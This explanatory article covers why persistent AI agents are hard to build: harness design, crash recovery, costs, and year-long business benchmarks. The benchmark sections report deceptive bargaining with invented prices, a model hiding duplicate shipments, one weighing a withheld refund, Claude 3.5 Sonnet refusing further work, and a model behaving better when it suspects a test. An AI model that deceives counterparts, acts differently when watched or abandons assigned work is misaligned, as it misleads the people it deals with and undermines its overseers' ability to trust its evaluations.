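# Why always-on AI agents are harder to build than agents that finish a task

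## What separates an always-on agent from one that finishes a task

An always-on agent is an AI program that works for a person or an organisation with no final task in view, and that carries its notes, duties and permissions from one piece of work to the next. An assistant that looks after somebody's mailbox for a year is an example. With most AI agents so far, a user sets a task, the agent carries it out, and the next task starts with nothing carried over. Developers have become good at building agents that finish tasks, but always-on agents have turned out to be harder to build, even though both kinds consist of the same parts.

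### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed while the model is in use. The model processes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Information outside the window does not affect the model's next words unless training has already put it into the weights.

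A model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a harness plus a model, where the harness supplies the prompts and tools, starts new turns, and manages context and memory. Say a user asks an agent to repair a program that crashes. The harness puts the request and a list of tools into the context window. The model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, perhaps to open a file. The harness runs the call and adds the file's contents to the window. The model then writes the next call, perhaps to edit the file, and after that one to run the tests. This loop of acting and observing continues until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

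Every turn of the loop adds tokens to the model's context window. The engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and the quality of a model's work starts to fall well before then. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces a long transcript with a shorter summary and loses some detail each time.

### What a reset does for an agent

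A task-bounded agent receives one task, works until it finishes or gives up, and then loses whatever it learned. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, reports that developers usually build, deploy and evaluate agents this way. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark paper, compares the loss to a form of amnesia in which patients keep their skills but cannot store new experiences. For example, an agent that spends an hour working out how to run a project's tests has to work it out again the next time it is given a task in that project.

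The reset also protects the agent. If an agent misreads a configuration file at ten o'clock and concludes that nobody uses a certain database, that false belief disappears when the task ends at eleven. The reset also clears a half-kept promise to report back to someone, a password that a user lent for one job, or a hostile instruction that the agent picked up from a web page. A file that the agent deleted stays deleted, but the next task does not build on the reasoning that led to the deletion. Safety is also simpler to think about. Ding and colleagues observe that a designer can confine most of the checking to a single task, because the agent is behaving well if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised.

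### Persistence rather than constant running

Ding and colleagues call an agent always-on if its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, depends on state it accumulated earlier and not only on the current prompt or task. A program that wakes once a day and acts on yesterday's notes meets this definition. Running around the clock isn't enough if the program wipes its memory after each request. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that in practice these agents spend most of their time asleep.

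The survey turns the definition into three conditions that can be tested on a real system. The agent has an identity that survives restarts, it owns durable state that it can change, and it can use that state in later actions. A record the agent never reads again therefore does not count. State includes memories, lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials, and the conditions that trigger an action. Where the state has consequences, Ding and colleagues add an obligation called temporal accountability. The system should be able to show what information it had, when it had it, and why it acted, and someone should be able to find and repair anything that bad state has affected. Many existing systems meet the three conditions but not this obligation.

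A coding assistant that stores a project's conventions and applies them a month later fits the definition, but a model that receives a year of chat history in one prompt does not, because somebody else decided what to keep.

An always-on agent has no final task, which distinguishes it from an agent that keeps notes through a three-week software migration and then shuts down for good. Osmani notes that people use "long-running" for at least three things: reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, and an identity that outlives any single task. A four-day programming job may involve the first two and still have an end, and its owner can measure progress towards that end. Jin and colleagues similarly distinguish long-lived agents from agents that work non-stop on a hard problem in mathematics or engineering, where the world usually stays the same while they work.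 A long-lived agent acts now and then in a world that changes independently of it, so the value of its answer depends on when it arrives. In one of their tests, the agent must warn of news that will move a market price, and a warning after the price has moved earns nothing.

An always-on agent in the full sense acts on state from earlier work and has no final task after which it stops. The mailbox assistant, for example, keeps running no matter how many emails it answers.

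### Two objectives

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, offers a precise way to put the difference. Let R(t) be the reward at step t, a number that expresses how well the agent is doing by its designer's lights. For a task-bounded agent the designer looks for the policy that maximises the expected total up to an end time T:

E[R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)]

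The E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this formula as the standard objective for tasks with a fixed horizon. Nothing that happens after T affects the objective, so an agent loses no reward for leaving a misleading note at the last step.

Take away T and the total can grow without limit, so that a good policy and a mediocre one may both add up to infinity. A common repair is to discount, which means giving each later reward a little less weight so that the sum stays finite. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prefer an objective that keeps the emphasis on the long run. They maximise the average reward per step, subject to a limit on how much the agent may compute at each step:

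lim inf (as T → ∞) of E[R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)] / T

The "lim inf" is a precaution for averages that never settle down. It takes the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.

Under this objective, information from the past is worth keeping only to the extent that it helps with later decisions. Researchers often test a continually learning system by checking how well it still performs its old tasks. Kumar and colleagues object that this can overrate remembering, since skill at a task that will never return adds nothing to the average. Even forgetting something that does recur may do little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly, as a software engineer might relearn a forgotten programming language for a year-long project. The agent also benefits from learning how the world changes, because it can then better judge what to keep. For example, questions about ice cream come back every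 summer, while interest in a politician fades when the term of office ends.

The limit on computation is what makes these choices necessary. With unlimited computing power and storage, an agent could keep its whole history and retrain its network from scratch after every observation, and it would have no reason to forget. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A large network learns both patterns and is then finished with learning. A network too small to hold both does better to learn the current season's pattern afresh each time the season comes round. Nothing about the rules of this world ever changes, and still the small agent never stops learning. (The authors compare it to people who work out every year how to fill in the same tax form.)

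They also solve a small case exactly. An agent has to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, where each digit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability. With enough memory, the agent can estimate that probability and in time predict as well as someone who knew it from the start. With only one bit of memory, the best it can do is store the latest digit and rely on its initial guess about the probability, so its predictions always fall short of that level. For a language-model agent, the corresponding limits are the context window and the cost of each token.

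Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that no finite stretch of bad behaviour affects the long-run average reward. If two agents are identical except that one acts badly for its first 10,000 steps, both get the same score, though someone relying on the agent during those steps would not consider them equal. Kumar and colleagues mention that one can add a second criterion, but they suspect that limits on the agent's capacity often make it unnecessary. An error that lasts does lower the average. For example, a false note that the agent consults every day reduces the reward at every later step.

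A more basic objection is that researchers estimate an expected total by running the agent many times from the same starting point, which they can't do in the real world. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that expected reward is the wrong measure for an agent that keeps learning. They also reject separate training and testing phases for such an agent, because all its past experience is training and all its future experience is testing. They would ask instead whether the agent could have done better by making some systematic change to its policy in the situations it actually met. They concede that these scores can't show which of two agents is better, because each agent meets different situations. Average reward under limited computation is still a clear goal for an always-on agent, but nobody can measure it from a single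 lifetime.

### Why separate tasks give little practice

Developers still mostly train and test agents on separate tasks, partly because the results are easy to check. In a coding task, the tests pass or fail, so developers can run the model eight times from a fresh start and reinforce whatever worked. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, observed that the great majority of work had used such settings because they are easier, and that the usual objective favours current tasks over later ones. Much of the control also sits outside the model, in the harness. According to Shkolnikov's *Artificial Id* (2026), the harness typically determines when to begin, what to aim for, how to check the result and when to stop. This gives the model little occasion to learn to do these things itself, and it doesn't learn to write careful notes if no later task depends on them.

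*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this matters by removing the reset between tasks in two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real software issues. Agents worked through up to 20 tasks in a row on GAIA2 and up to 40 on SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks and grading were unchanged, so each result could be compared with the same task done in isolation. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed on average within 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points of their isolated scores, respectively. DeepSeek v4 Pro, which had done about as well as they did on the software issues in isolation, lost 5.9 points on average. GPT-5.4 did become less consistent on SWE-Bench Pro. Its success rate moved by only 0.2 points, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

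All three models also wrote 20 to 60% fewer tokens and reused what they had made earlier, sometimes including its flaws. One agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Later tasks reused the script without checking whether the user had more contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents whose scripts had a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those whose scripts checked that they had retrieved every record. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. When Froger and colleagues let the agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history on SWE-Bench Pro, every model did worse than with the smaller context window and its summaries.

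The researchers tested the effect of practice by training a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on 9,600 assistant tasks. When it trained on the tasks in isolation, its average reward rose by 3%, from 0.537 to 0.555. When the same tasks followed a long earlier history, the reward started far lower and rose by 91%, from 0.232 to 0.443. The researchers then tested the models on software issues, which the training had not included. The original model scored 20.2 points lower on issues in sequence than in isolation. Training on isolated tasks left that gap at 21.9 points, while training inside continuing sessions cut it to 6.0. Training on single tasks that followed a long history cut it to 6.3, so most of the gain came from the history itself. Practice on several tasks in a row mainly made the agent more efficient. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model on long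 series of tasks and has it update its own notes between them.

Even this is a mild version of the always-on case, because Froger and colleagues removed the resets but still gave every task an end point and a grade. An agent with no final task has to meet five demands at once. It has to stay coherent, holding to its purpose and instructions over weeks or months. It has to fit an ever longer history into a limited context. It has to recover from its own mistakes, although only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed offer any way to roll back the effects of bad state. It has to learn from experience, but some systems built to do so performed worse than a version with no memory. And it has to divide its time among its goals.

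## An agent that sleeps and wakes: Anthropic's 2026 design

An agent is unlikely to meet these demands if it misses messages or loses its notes when a server restarts. A guide that William Hu wrote for Anthropic in November 2026 describes software that prevents both problems. While the agent sleeps, it uses no tokens and exists only as stored records. An event, such as a new message, wakes it and starts a run. The run takes place in a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls. The agent handles the event, records what happened and goes back to sleep.

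Within a run, the agent acts and observes in a loop, like any other agent. It differs in the five parts around that loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

Some developers keep the whole agent running as a continuous service. *Autonomous agents that sleep*, an engineer's account of an alternative, argues that this makes the long-lived part of the system expensive to run, hard to interrupt and easy to lose. Instead, a small ordinary program can hold the list of open work and call the agent for one turn at a time.

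### Two events in the same second

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. Once the agent has quotes from suppliers, the manager may take two days to accept a price, and delivery may take three weeks after the order. Suppose a furniture workshop has a similar agent. At nine on Monday morning, a supplier writes that oak boards will cost $44 instead of $40 and asks whether the workshop still wants the 100 it has on order. A timer for the weekly purchasing report goes off in the same second, and the server crashes twenty seconds later.

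In the simplest arrangement, the mail service and the timer would each call the agent directly. Anthropic warns that two events arriving together can then start competing runs. Here, both runs load the agent's notes while the price is still $40. One run changes the price to $44. The other writes its report with the old price and saves its own copy of the notes, which erases the change. The crash can do more damage, because a direct call exists only in the server's working memory and the restart leaves no record that the supplier wrote.

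With an event inbox, nothing calls the agent directly. The inbox has a durable list of events, usually a database table, a handler that writes new events to the list, and a worker that reads from it. The handler does no thinking, so it can store both events within a fraction of a second, long before the crash. Each event also has a status. If the worker takes one event at a time, the morning goes like this:

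| Time | Supplier's email | Weekly report |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | waiting | waiting |
| 9:00:01 | in progress | waiting |
| 9:00:20, server crashes | in progress | waiting |
| 9:01, server restarts | waiting again | waiting |
| 9:02 | in progress | waiting |
| 9:04 | done | in progress |
| 9:06 | done | done |

After the restart, the worker finds an event marked "in progress" that no run is handling, and puts it back in the queue. In this example, the worker takes the email first and starts the report only once the new price is in the notes. A longer queue would need some way of choosing which event to take next. If several workers share the list, each must also take a lock before it starts, so that no two pick up the same event.

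The handler should confirm receipt only after it has stored the event. If the server dies before that, the mail service gets no confirmation and can try again. But if the server dies after storing the email and before confirming it, the mail service sends a second copy. The handler can recognize the copy by a unique identifier, such as the email's message number, and drop it.

Removing duplicates from the list catches an email that arrives twice, but it doesn't stop the agent from handling an email twice when it arrived only once, as in the table.

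### Timers, memory, permissions and the outbox

The timer for the report also has to survive the crash. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* warns that timers held in a running program disappear when the program stops, while schedules stored in a database remain and can wake the agent later. If the server is down for six hours, an agent that checks its mail every half hour misses twelve checks, and its designer has to decide whether it should run them all when it comes back. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* says that the Hermes agent merges missed checks into one and handles a waiting message from the user first. Merging suits a mail check, but not a daily report that has to cover its own day. A timer that fires on schedule also doesn't prove that any work got done. If the model's provider refuses every request because the account has reached its usage limit,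 the timer keeps firing but each run fails, so the record written at the end of a run is the one worth watching.

Memory matters because each new run may start with an empty context window. The harness could replay the whole history, but Google's *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* reports that this is costly over weeks and that a model resuming after a three-day pause with a huge block of history often invents intermediate steps. Cloudflare's guide describes two cheaper methods. Before it sleeps, the agent can write a short note on what it is waiting for and what to do with the answer, or it can keep a structured plan and look up which step it has reached. The guide describes the plan as the most robust choice. For the oak boards, the plan might read: step 3 of 5, order sent, waiting for the supplier to confirm, ask the owner if the price changes.

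Summaries lose detail, so Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service for agents, stores the full log of a session outside the context window, where the model can fetch the parts it needs. It is harder to decide which notes are worth writing.

Sleeping introduces some failures of its own. MongoDB's *State & Persistence* (2026) describes one that can occur when developers update the software while a run is suspended. If the new code expects a field that the old saved state lacks, every attempt to resume fails in the same way. The update looks successful, and the fault appears only when the agent tries to resume an old run. A temporary login token can also expire while the agent waits.

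Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal agent, can read and draft on its own, but it needs the user's approval before it sends a message, pays, signs or deletes (DoNews, *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*). OpenAI's dots, which are always-on agents with their own cloud computers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*), have a similar limit. When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it has only read-only tools (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

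Asking for approval fits this cycle well because the agent can ask, go to sleep, and treat the answer as another event, even if it comes two days later. Credentials need protection because they stay in place between runs. According to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026), Anthropic's service keeps access keys where the agent never sees them in plain text. An attacker who emails the agent therefore can't trick it into revealing a key, but might still trick it into using one.

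The outbox carries the agent's work to the user. Database engineers have long used a pattern of the same name, which the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) applies to agents. The program writes a job's result and the record of its completion in a single transaction, so the database saves either both or neither. In the workshop, the finished report and the status "done" enter the database together, and a separate program then delivers the report. If the server crashes during the transaction, neither is saved and the agent can safely start again, but if it crashes afterwards, both are saved and the agent skips the job.

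### Why a payment is harder to repeat than a sum

A crash may force the agent to repeat part of a run. Adding up the month's orders again does no harm, but a payment or a message changes something outside the agent's own database.

Suppose the agent emails the supplier to confirm the order, and the server crashes before the harness records that the email was sent. After the restart, the records show no email, so the agent sends another. The documentation of ravi-engine, a small agent project, calls the time between sending and recording the crash window and describes it as unavoidable. If the harness instead records the email before sending it, a crash in between means the supplier never receives it. Because no single transaction covers both the agent's database and the supplier's mail server, the designer has to choose between risking a duplicate email and risking a missing one.

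A better option for payments, if the payment service supports it, is for the agent to attach an identifier to its request. The service then ignores any later request with the same identifier. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Ordinary email doesn't guarantee this, so the harness can at best check the sent folder before it tries again.

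Identifiers work well for conventional software because a restarted program makes exactly the same request, but a language model may make a different one. MongoDB cites an example from ACRFence, a 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues, in which an agent transfers $500 and somebody then restores the agent to a state saved just before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new identifier, so the bank finds no match and the customer pays twice.

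Computing the identifier from the content of the request only partly solves this. In ravi-engine, the identifier depends on the run, the step number, the type of action and the action's details, so an identical step always gets the same identifier. But if the model words the payment reference as "oak boards, May" the first time and "May order, oak" the second, the two attempts get different identifiers.

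MongoDB's answer is to replay the recorded decision instead of calling the model again. The harness stores the complete request, including its identifier, before sending anything. After a crash it resends the stored request, and the payment service discards it if it already received the first one. If the crash came before the harness stored the request, no money has moved and the model can make a new decision. Prakash describes the general method, durable execution, in which the system records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure the program runs again from the start and skips the steps it has already completed.

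If an agent wakes up hours later, replay may repeat a decision that is no longer a good one. An order for boards at $40 made sense before the supplier's email but may not make sense after it. Cloudflare's guide suggests a time limit for a similar case, in which a crash interrupts a chat reply. If more than a few minutes have passed, the developer can save the unfinished text and not let the agent continue. For a payment, somebody would first have to find out whether the original request went through.

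### What sleeping saves

*Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes an engineer's attempt to build personal assistants cheaply. Keeping a container (a small isolated server) running for each assistant would have meant paying around the clock for something that waits 99% of the time. Baeke's assistants run on machines that the cloud provider suspends and restores, and each is awake for a few minutes a day. The same reasoning applies to large numbers of agents. According to Cloudflare's guide, if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need computing power at any moment. That is an average, and more will wake at once if everybody wants a briefing at seven in the morning.

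The daily cost of one agent is roughly

24 × s × f + n × w

where s is the price of a server per hour, f the share of the day for which the server runs, n the number of wake-ups and w the model's cost per wake-up. Assume that a server costs 5 cents an hour. Assume also that at each check the model reads 20,000 tokens at $5 per million and writes 1,000 at $25 per million, which comes to 12.5 cents. The daily totals are then:

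| | Server always running | Server running 1% of the day |
|---|---|---|
| A check every half hour (48 a day) | $7.20 | $6.01 |
| A check every four hours (6 a day) | $1.95 | $0.76 |

Letting the server sleep saves $1.19 a day in both cases, while checking less often saves $5.25. At these prices, most of the money goes on waking the model, and a check that finds nothing new costs about as much as one that finds something. Waking the agent only when a message arrives avoids the empty checks, if the mail service or other source can send a notification.

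The makers of these products face the same trade-off. DoNews reports that Meta's personal agent, Muse, wakes about every 30 minutes, while Duet wakes only every few hours. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026), Duet's checks count towards the subscriber's normal usage limit, and Anthropic explained that shorter intervals would use up that limit faster. OpenAI at first offered dots only on its more expensive plans. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman gave their heavy use of computing power as one reason, and that the company extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December after making them more efficient.

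Hu's guide gives falling prices as one of two reasons for the return of always-on agents. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and 40% less on typical workloads. A quick mailbox check is probably more like a typical workload, and a 40% reduction would lower the cost of the 48 daily checks in the example from $6.00 to $3.60.

### What the design leaves to the model

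Most of this is the kind of reliability engineering that banks and online shops also need. If the developers build it properly, every event on the list gets a run, runs don't overwrite each other's notes, and a crash delays work without losing it. But the status "done" records only that a run ended. The agent may have ignored the supplier's question or agreed to a price the owner would have refused.

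In the workshop, the model has to decide whether an extra $400 on the order justifies interrupting the owner or can wait for the weekly report. Approval rules stop the agent from sending the reply alone, but they don't help if it never raises the matter. On its *Claude Duet* product page, Anthropic promises a message when something needs the user, and the model has to decide what does. Hu's other reason for the return of always-on agents is that newer models better understand what users want and when to check in with them. As 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic推出个人智能体*, Anthropic concedes that the preview version of Duet can misjudge urgency or miss new items between its checks.

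The storage also can't ensure that a note is correct. If the agent misreads the new price as $4.40 and saves it, the database will keep that figure through every restart, and the agent will use it to plan orders in later runs.

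## A year of running a vending machine business

A wrong price in an agent's notes may cost little on the first day but a lot over a year. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is meant to measure agents' long-term coherence by having them run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. They picked a vending machine because every part of the job is easy: the agent orders drinks and snacks, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. If an agent does all this well for three months and then fails, the difficulty of a single step is unlikely to be the cause.

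### Collapse after a misread delivery

Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day to operate the machine. It used a search engine to look for wholesalers and ordered by email. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, using real product information. A formula set each day's sales based on the prices, the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety on offer. The agent could see the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and could store notes outside that window. A trial ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, including unsold stock.

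Over five trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844. GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it started with. Results also varied widely between trials of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person in its best trials, but in its worst it made no sales and ended with $476.

Most of the collapses began the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the model treated the goods as delivered and told the sub-agent that did the physical work to load them into the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The model could have checked the stock again that evening, but it usually looked for a larger problem instead.

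In its shortest trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misremembered the rules, believed that ten days without sales meant failure, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and then refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money and threatened legal action at one second's notice. o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing tool calls in ordinary prose instead of making them. Messages like these stayed in each model's history, which probably made its false belief harder to drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover, more than 800 messages after declaring its business a failure. It noticed from the date of an email that it had tried to load the goods before they arrived, and it began selling again.

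Running out of room in the context window doesn't seem to explain why the agents stopped selling. Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which the 30,000-token window first filled with the day on which sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window filled on day 51 and its sales stopped on day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling around day 25, although its window didn't fill until day 111. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse than agents that could see less.

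The nine averages make it unlikely that a full context window triggered the collapses, but they are thin evidence, and some trials may still have failed because a particular fact had dropped out of the window. The ability to take notes didn't prevent the collapses either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never looked one up.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee, but the trial lasts a simulated year, and suppliers and customers are harder to deal with. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or attract the agent with one offer and then switch to a worse one, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries can come late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version. It goes bankrupt if it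 fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

Running the business for a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the context window holds 69,000 tokens and the harness trims older material automatically. The agent therefore sees only a small part of its year at any moment.

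Scores have risen quickly. Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with $5,478. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added results for three more models that month. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that by 15 November Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth.

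The research group Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. The table compares some of the scores with that figure.

| Model | Average balance after one year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
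| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The $63,000 is an estimate rather than an achieved score, so the percentages are rough. The straight line Andon Labs fits to the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that pace, the record would reach $63,000 in another four to five years, though progress may not follow a straight line.

### Steady work and good prices

In the first version of the test, every model used its tools less as the months went by. Andon Labs now finds that the top models work at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding cheaper suppliers. These findings suggest that the best models can mostly sustain the work for the whole year, and that their lead over other models increasingly comes from skill at business.

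新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and that it bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. If a can sells for $2.50 and the agent buys it for $1.40 instead of $1.00, its profit per can falls by more than a quarter, from $1.50 to $1.10, even if it never misses a delivery. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, although it was newer. Petersson's 2026 talk *Vending-Bench* connects the drop with Anthropic's removal of a part of the training that was meant to teach business skills. If that is the reason, two models with similar general ability can earn very different amounts.

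新智元 also mentions poor memory among Fable 5.2's weaknesses, which somewhat complicates the explanation. A final balance does little to distinguish between the causes. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of vending businesses, argues more generally that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

Some of the bargaining is also dishonest. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another trial, it quoted prices that its supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched them. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes, as a standing policy, that it should hide them. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, because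 models also misremember prices.

According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 suspected that it was taking a test, and recalled from the paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed down and a test question when a customer complained. It was partly right, since Andon Labs' public description lists both events. Andon Labs told its followers that caution explained only part of the model's low score.

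This matters because a model may behave differently when it thinks nothing is at stake. Petersson describes an earlier case in which a Fable model considered withholding a refund for a defective item on the grounds that the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested a different setting, where a model could take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1. A vending score for a model like Fable 5.2 therefore reflects both its business skill and its guesses about the test.

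### When the results come late

A vending machine gives quick feedback. If the cola costs too much, sales are poor the next morning. In many businesses, a bad decision looks fine for days or weeks, and the agent makes many more decisions that depend on it before the problem shows.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds this delay into a simulated online shop that also runs for 365 days. The agent can offer 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843, which is based on real records from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and it can act every 12 simulated hours. The shop holds no stock, so when a customer places an order, it immediately pays a supplier to send the product.

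Under normal conditions, the supplier takes up to 47 hours to dispatch an order, and delivery takes up to another 72. The customer's payment, or a refund or bad review, may then take another week to arrive. An order can therefore take almost 12 days to complete, and the agent can act more than 20 more times in that period. It may use every one of those turns to promote a product that customers are about to return. Selling too fast is also risky. If each product costs 40 yuan, 50 quick sales use up the starting cash before any customer's money arrives. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a similar simulation, two trials of GPT-5.5 ended in bankruptcy as early as day 17, before any revenue had settled.

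Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with two harnesses. ReAct is a minimal loop around the shop's tools, while Hermes adds memory, planning and reusable written skills. Three people with no experience of online selling ended the year with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, reached 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average. A simple program that dropped unsold products and replaced them from the daily market report made 24,480 yuan, beating six of the 16 combinations of model and harness. The human players moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, while several models stayed with cheap ones all year.

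These results bear on Andon Labs' judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, fourth on its September leaderboard, stayed busy in MerchantBench too. With the minimal harness, it used the shop's tools in at least 99.4% of its chances to act in every 30-day period. It still finished with less than a fifth of the human average, so a failure to keep working was evidently not its problem. Other models did become less effective over time. With the same harness, Qwen3.7-Max did something effective in 68% of its chances to act in its first quarter and 23% in its last.

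Shi and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of coherence. An agent has operational coherence if it keeps acting and following up on earlier decisions. It has strategic coherence if its decisions continue to serve the goal and change as evidence comes in. Steady tool use shows only operational coherence. Measuring it would reveal an agent that has stopped working, like o3-mini in 2025, but not one that keeps following a mistaken plan.

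Three of the MerchantBench trials show how a mistaken plan takes hold:

- Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. In fact, demand for each product was independent. It went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.
- Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and then took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 chances, though it still had useful moves available.
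- Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the final date as day 285. On day 282 it stopped filling empty places in the shop, with 83 days to go, and noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

All three used Hermes, the harness with more memory, and on average that harness raised final assets by 53%. So memory helped overall, but it also carried errors forward. MerchantBench adds to the vending results by showing that an agent can be active all year and fail to learn from it. The tests predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and the best models of December 2026 may well do better.

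### Real shops and real customers

With Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment from simulation to a real shop. Anthropic explained that this was the logical step after Vending-Bench, because models' economic usefulness depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month under the name Claudius. It had a notes tool, web search and a channel for talking to customers. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by selling popular products and included a warning that a balance below zero meant bankruptcy.

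The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked Claudius into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost, and that for a while it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that it repeatedly set wrong prices and invented an account with the payment service Venmo. The office staff argued for discounts for fun, which customers in the original simulation could not do because a formula decided what they bought.

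In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database, better search and tools for managing stock. It also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, and the business expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, according to the copy of Anthropic's report in newsmode MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026). newsmode's summary credits fixed procedures and price checks more than pressure on the agent. The models improved at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. The Decoder reports that the agent also remained open to manipulation and made legal errors.

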